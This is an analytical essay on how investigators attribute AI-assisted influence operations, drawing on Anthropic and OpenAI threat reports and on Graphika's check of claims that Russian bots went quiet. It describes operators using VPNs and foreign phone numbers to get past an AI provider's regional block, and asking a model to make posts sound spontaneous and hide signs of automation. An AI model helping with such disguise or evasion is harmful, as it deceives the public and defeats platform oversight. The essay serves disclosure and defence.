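Anthropic concludes from contextual evidence that LKM was probably selling influence to whoever paid. The sites changed political sides and sometimes rewrote one news story in opposite directions for different audiences. This conclusion is plausible, but the articles were also designed to improve the sites' search rankings. An agency might publish political stories from all sides to build up websites whose links or advertising space it could sell later, in which case many of the articles had no client.

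Anthropic found one possible clue in 318 articles about the Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government's position on Rwanda and on regional mineral deals. In the network's first few weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the Congo. Anthropic suspects one or more customers with a stake in the conflict, but couldn't confirm any and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The articles make up less than 4% of the network's known output, and a mining company or a political supporter abroad might have wanted them as much as the government did.

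*L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a Radio France Internationale story carried by PressAfrik, named LKM but said that nobody had identified its clients.

Researchers without an AI developer's records can sometimes identify an operator too. DFRLab's *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* (2024) attributed a site called Ebene Media TV to CSS Engineering, a Cameroonian business that had already been caught spreading pro-Russian content. The site often copied articles from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The copying is good evidence of the site's slant, but it doesn't show that Russia paid for the site, since anyone can copy free articles.

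### Iranian operators who named their employers

In the cases that Anthropic labels GTG-34001, the operators themselves supplied much of the evidence. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the operators used VPNs to disguise their location and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were.

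Anthropic describes three operations. It linked one to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry, and another to a regional Islamic Propaganda Office, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. It linked the third to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

What an operator tells a chatbot about their employer may be false. A freelancer might claim to work for a ministry to sound important, or put a ministry's logo on a sample document to win a contract. But these operators were trying to hide, so they had little reason to invent an employer that would give them away. Their documents also carried institutional branding, and public sources confirmed the roles of the two people leading the Mashhad command room. For the Bina official, Anthropic combined public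 sources with technical records from the account.

This is stronger evidence of an employer than anything Anthropic published about LKM, though it is weaker evidence of who gave the orders. Anthropic concludes that each operator worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which could include contractors. All three operations cited "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine under which Iranian institutions treat propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. Many Iranian institutions follow that doctrine, so the operations could have cited it without having a common commander.

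Anthropic's account includes no response from the institutions. Anthropic calls the operations "state-aligned", although the ICCO belongs to a ministry. As the EEAS uses the term, it would mean that investigators couldn't prove a connection to the state, so readers can't safely compare labels from different organisations.

The table sets out Anthropic's findings on these cases and three others from the same report.

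| Case | Operator | Client | State direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news sites | LKM Company | Not identified | No evidence found |
| Iranian institutions | People working within or for three named bodies | The same bodies, by implication | State institutions involved; chain of command not shown |
| Malaysian election platform | Linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Not identified | Not established |
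| Bangladesh false news | One person in Gaibandha District | Not identified | No evidence found |
| UAE-linked operation | One person, not publicly named | The operator funded the amplifying accounts | Linked to UAE officials with high confidence |

Investigators don't always reach the four findings in order. In the last row, for example, Anthropic said whom the operation served without publicly naming the person who ran it.

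### Two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI kept apart

Two networks that post the same material may not be run by the same people. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes an X account that posted a cartoon of President Trump made with ChatGPT. The account had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had shared. OpenAI decided that the shared images were not enough to establish a connection. That seems right, because anyone, including a genuine supporter of China, can download an image and post it again.

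OpenAI connected the tariffs campaign to another group of X accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. These accounts repeatedly interacted with and amplified the campaign's accounts. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post and found that they all appeared inauthentic, had joined in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

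If hundreds of ordinary people had also quoted the post, the overlap would have been weak evidence. But OpenAI was the target of the false claims, so it had a stake in the result. It described the connection only as likely.

OpenAI was more cautious about who employed the operators. The operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for risk assessments of protests and police incidents, using terms common in China's public security system. One called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that the work was likely aligned with the Communist Party's interests but couldn't identify an institution. Such prompts could come from police officers or from a company with police clients.

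### The day the Russian bots supposedly went quiet

Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD party and Britain's Reform UK had stopped posting. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views.

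The most commonly cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of that traffic came from software collecting web pages for Yandex's search engine and had nothing to do with social media accounts. Someone nevertheless put Reform UK's logo beside the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, and that version got 674,000 views.

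Graphika tested the claims against its own records of the communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The 4% drop was well within the usual variation, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. In every community named in the viral posts, the most prolific accounts were still posting. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

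Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a different chart, which showed AfD activity falling by 30% and then 56%. He added that the drop would be telling if confirmed. The chart named no platform or source, but the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse in activity.

Graphika's result doesn't rule out Russian accounts in these communities, because an operator could run them from servers outside Russia or from ones the drones didn't hit. If some accounts had stopped when Yandex went offline, that would have suggested they relied on its servers, but it would have proved less than people assumed, because Yandex's customers also include private companies and individuals.

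In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where an account appeared to be based, which gave users another way to guess at its origins. People quickly found popular accounts that posed as patriotic Americans but had labels showing a foreign location. A VPN or recent travel could make a label misleading, though, and X soon withdrew a separate label for where an account had been created because the data was unreliable for some older accounts. People also circulated screenshots that supposedly showed the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel. Nikita Bier of X called them fake and said X had never shown a location for government accounts.

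This kind of label is more useful for questioning a persona's story than for naming its operator. One helped undermine the biography of "Ervin B. Hoskins", a supposedly American writer, because it matched Instagram's data and OpenAI's evidence of an Iranian operation. On its own, a label that places a pro-Trump account in Nigeria could mean that a foreign government runs it, that the owner is earning money from X's payments to popular accounts, or that the owner is an American living in Lagos.

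### What AI personas change

Some of the behavioural clues that exposed earlier personas are becoming less useful. A language model can correct the kind of spelling mistake that Peace Data made in a headline, and it doesn't stop posting on Russian holidays. Because the Bangladeshi operator scheduled the YouTube videos, their publication times didn't show when anyone was working.

Language mistakes can still provide clues because people still handle parts of the work. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT to translate video scripts into French. A caption in one video contained "ces" instead of "ses", which sounds the same, but ChatGPT's translation didn't contain the mistake. OpenAI thinks someone or something transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody with good French checked it. An investigator with only the video would have learned about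 a weakness in the production process, but not the operators' native language.

Investigators can also now infer less about an operation's resources from its quality. Anthropic found that one person using AI could run cyberattacks that had previously required a skilled team, so sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was responsible. The same probably applies to personas. A convincing network of them once suggested an organisation with paid writers and translators, but it might now be the work of one person using AI.

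Hiring a contractor hides the client with or without AI. But if AI lets a small agency offer what only a large one could before, clients will have more agencies to choose from, with fewer employees who might reveal the client. The accounts behind Stop News also made adverts for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling, so OpenAI inferred that a marketing company probably ran it. That helps identify the type of operator but not the client. An agency's other commercial work may even make its clients harder to identify, since an outsider can't tell which customer ordered which job.

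Automation also creates new evidence, because an operator has to give a model instructions. The Kenyan operator reused a political template word for word to advertise shops under the name "Elkins Marketer", which connected the political posts to a marketing business. In the MEK-linked operation, operators in separate workspaces often used the phrase "per our contract" and referred to the movement's leadership. The UAE-linked operator's doctrine file named the officials meant to receive the work. Earlier investigators would usually have needed a leak or a seized computer to see anything similar.

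Attempts at concealment can also become evidence. Operators asked Claude to make posts sound spontaneous and to remove signs of automated writing. Claude's developer can see these requests, which are hidden from ordinary readers of the posts.

Investigators have to interpret reused instructions carefully, though. One operator in Anthropic's report was building a course to teach the workflow to others. If such courses become common, two networks with identical prompts may share only a teacher. Central memory files also let people produce material for one operation without knowing each other, so identifying one of them may reveal little about the rest. And someone could copy, sell or plant a persona's memory file, just as criminals already trade stolen accounts.

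These methods work only if someone can see the persona's files. With an open-weight model, as in the autonomous campaigns run on Chinese models, the instructions and memories may exist only on the operator's computer. Investigators must then rely on platform records, informants and seized equipment. Seized equipment could be unusually revealing, because a persona that remembers its contacts needs a record of what they told it. That record would also show police whom the persona had approached and what it was used to seek from them.

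### Who can check a company's attribution?

Malaysia is a good example of how little outsiders can do with a company's findings. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reported on 18 November that the national regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), was seeking more information from Anthropic about the platform aimed at Malaysian voters.

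Five days later the inquiry had made no progress. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching told Parliament the regulator had nothing new to work with because Anthropic had not replied. When Wan Saiful Wan Jan, a member of Parliament, complained that her answer was the same as on 11 November, she said she could only give a different one if there were new developments.

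Anthropic may have good reasons for the delay, since privacy law can restrict what an American company gives a foreign government. The regulator may also have had options besides waiting. Anthropic had published indicators, including web domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake accounts, so investigators could have questioned the hosting companies and X. Those inquiries might have confirmed that the accounts were linked and perhaps shown who had rented the servers, but they would have been less likely to reveal who had bought access to the platform.

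Malaysia's national communications regulator also has an interest in the outcome of an investigation. Anthropic reported that the operator had sought a contract with the regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The operator had also received a request to inflate views for the sitting prime minister. Neither fact shows that the government did anything wrong, but Malaysians might reasonably prefer an investigator who doesn't answer to the government.

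Outside checks work better when much of the evidence is public. In October 2024, OpenAI rated Stop News Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with several British websites. VIGINUM and open-source researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category Two. Outsiders could check the operation's reach by examining the websites, but they would have had much more trouble correcting a mistake about who ran it, because most of that evidence was in OpenAI's own records.

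Outside researchers can also be involved from the start. All Eyes on Wagner and its partner organisation INPACT gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African operator, and their work independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. This is better than relying on the company's word alone. But when the same researchers provide both the tip and the confirmation, an early mistake could go unnoticed, so confirmation from a second outside group would add certainty.

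Companies can't publish everything, because private messages may expose victims and detailed descriptions of methods would help the next operator. They could still let an independent reviewer examine the evidence confidentially. At a minimum, they could say separately how confident they are in each of the four findings and what type of evidence supports it. Anthropic could tell readers whether LKM's name came from payment records, an email address or the operator's own words without revealing any of them.
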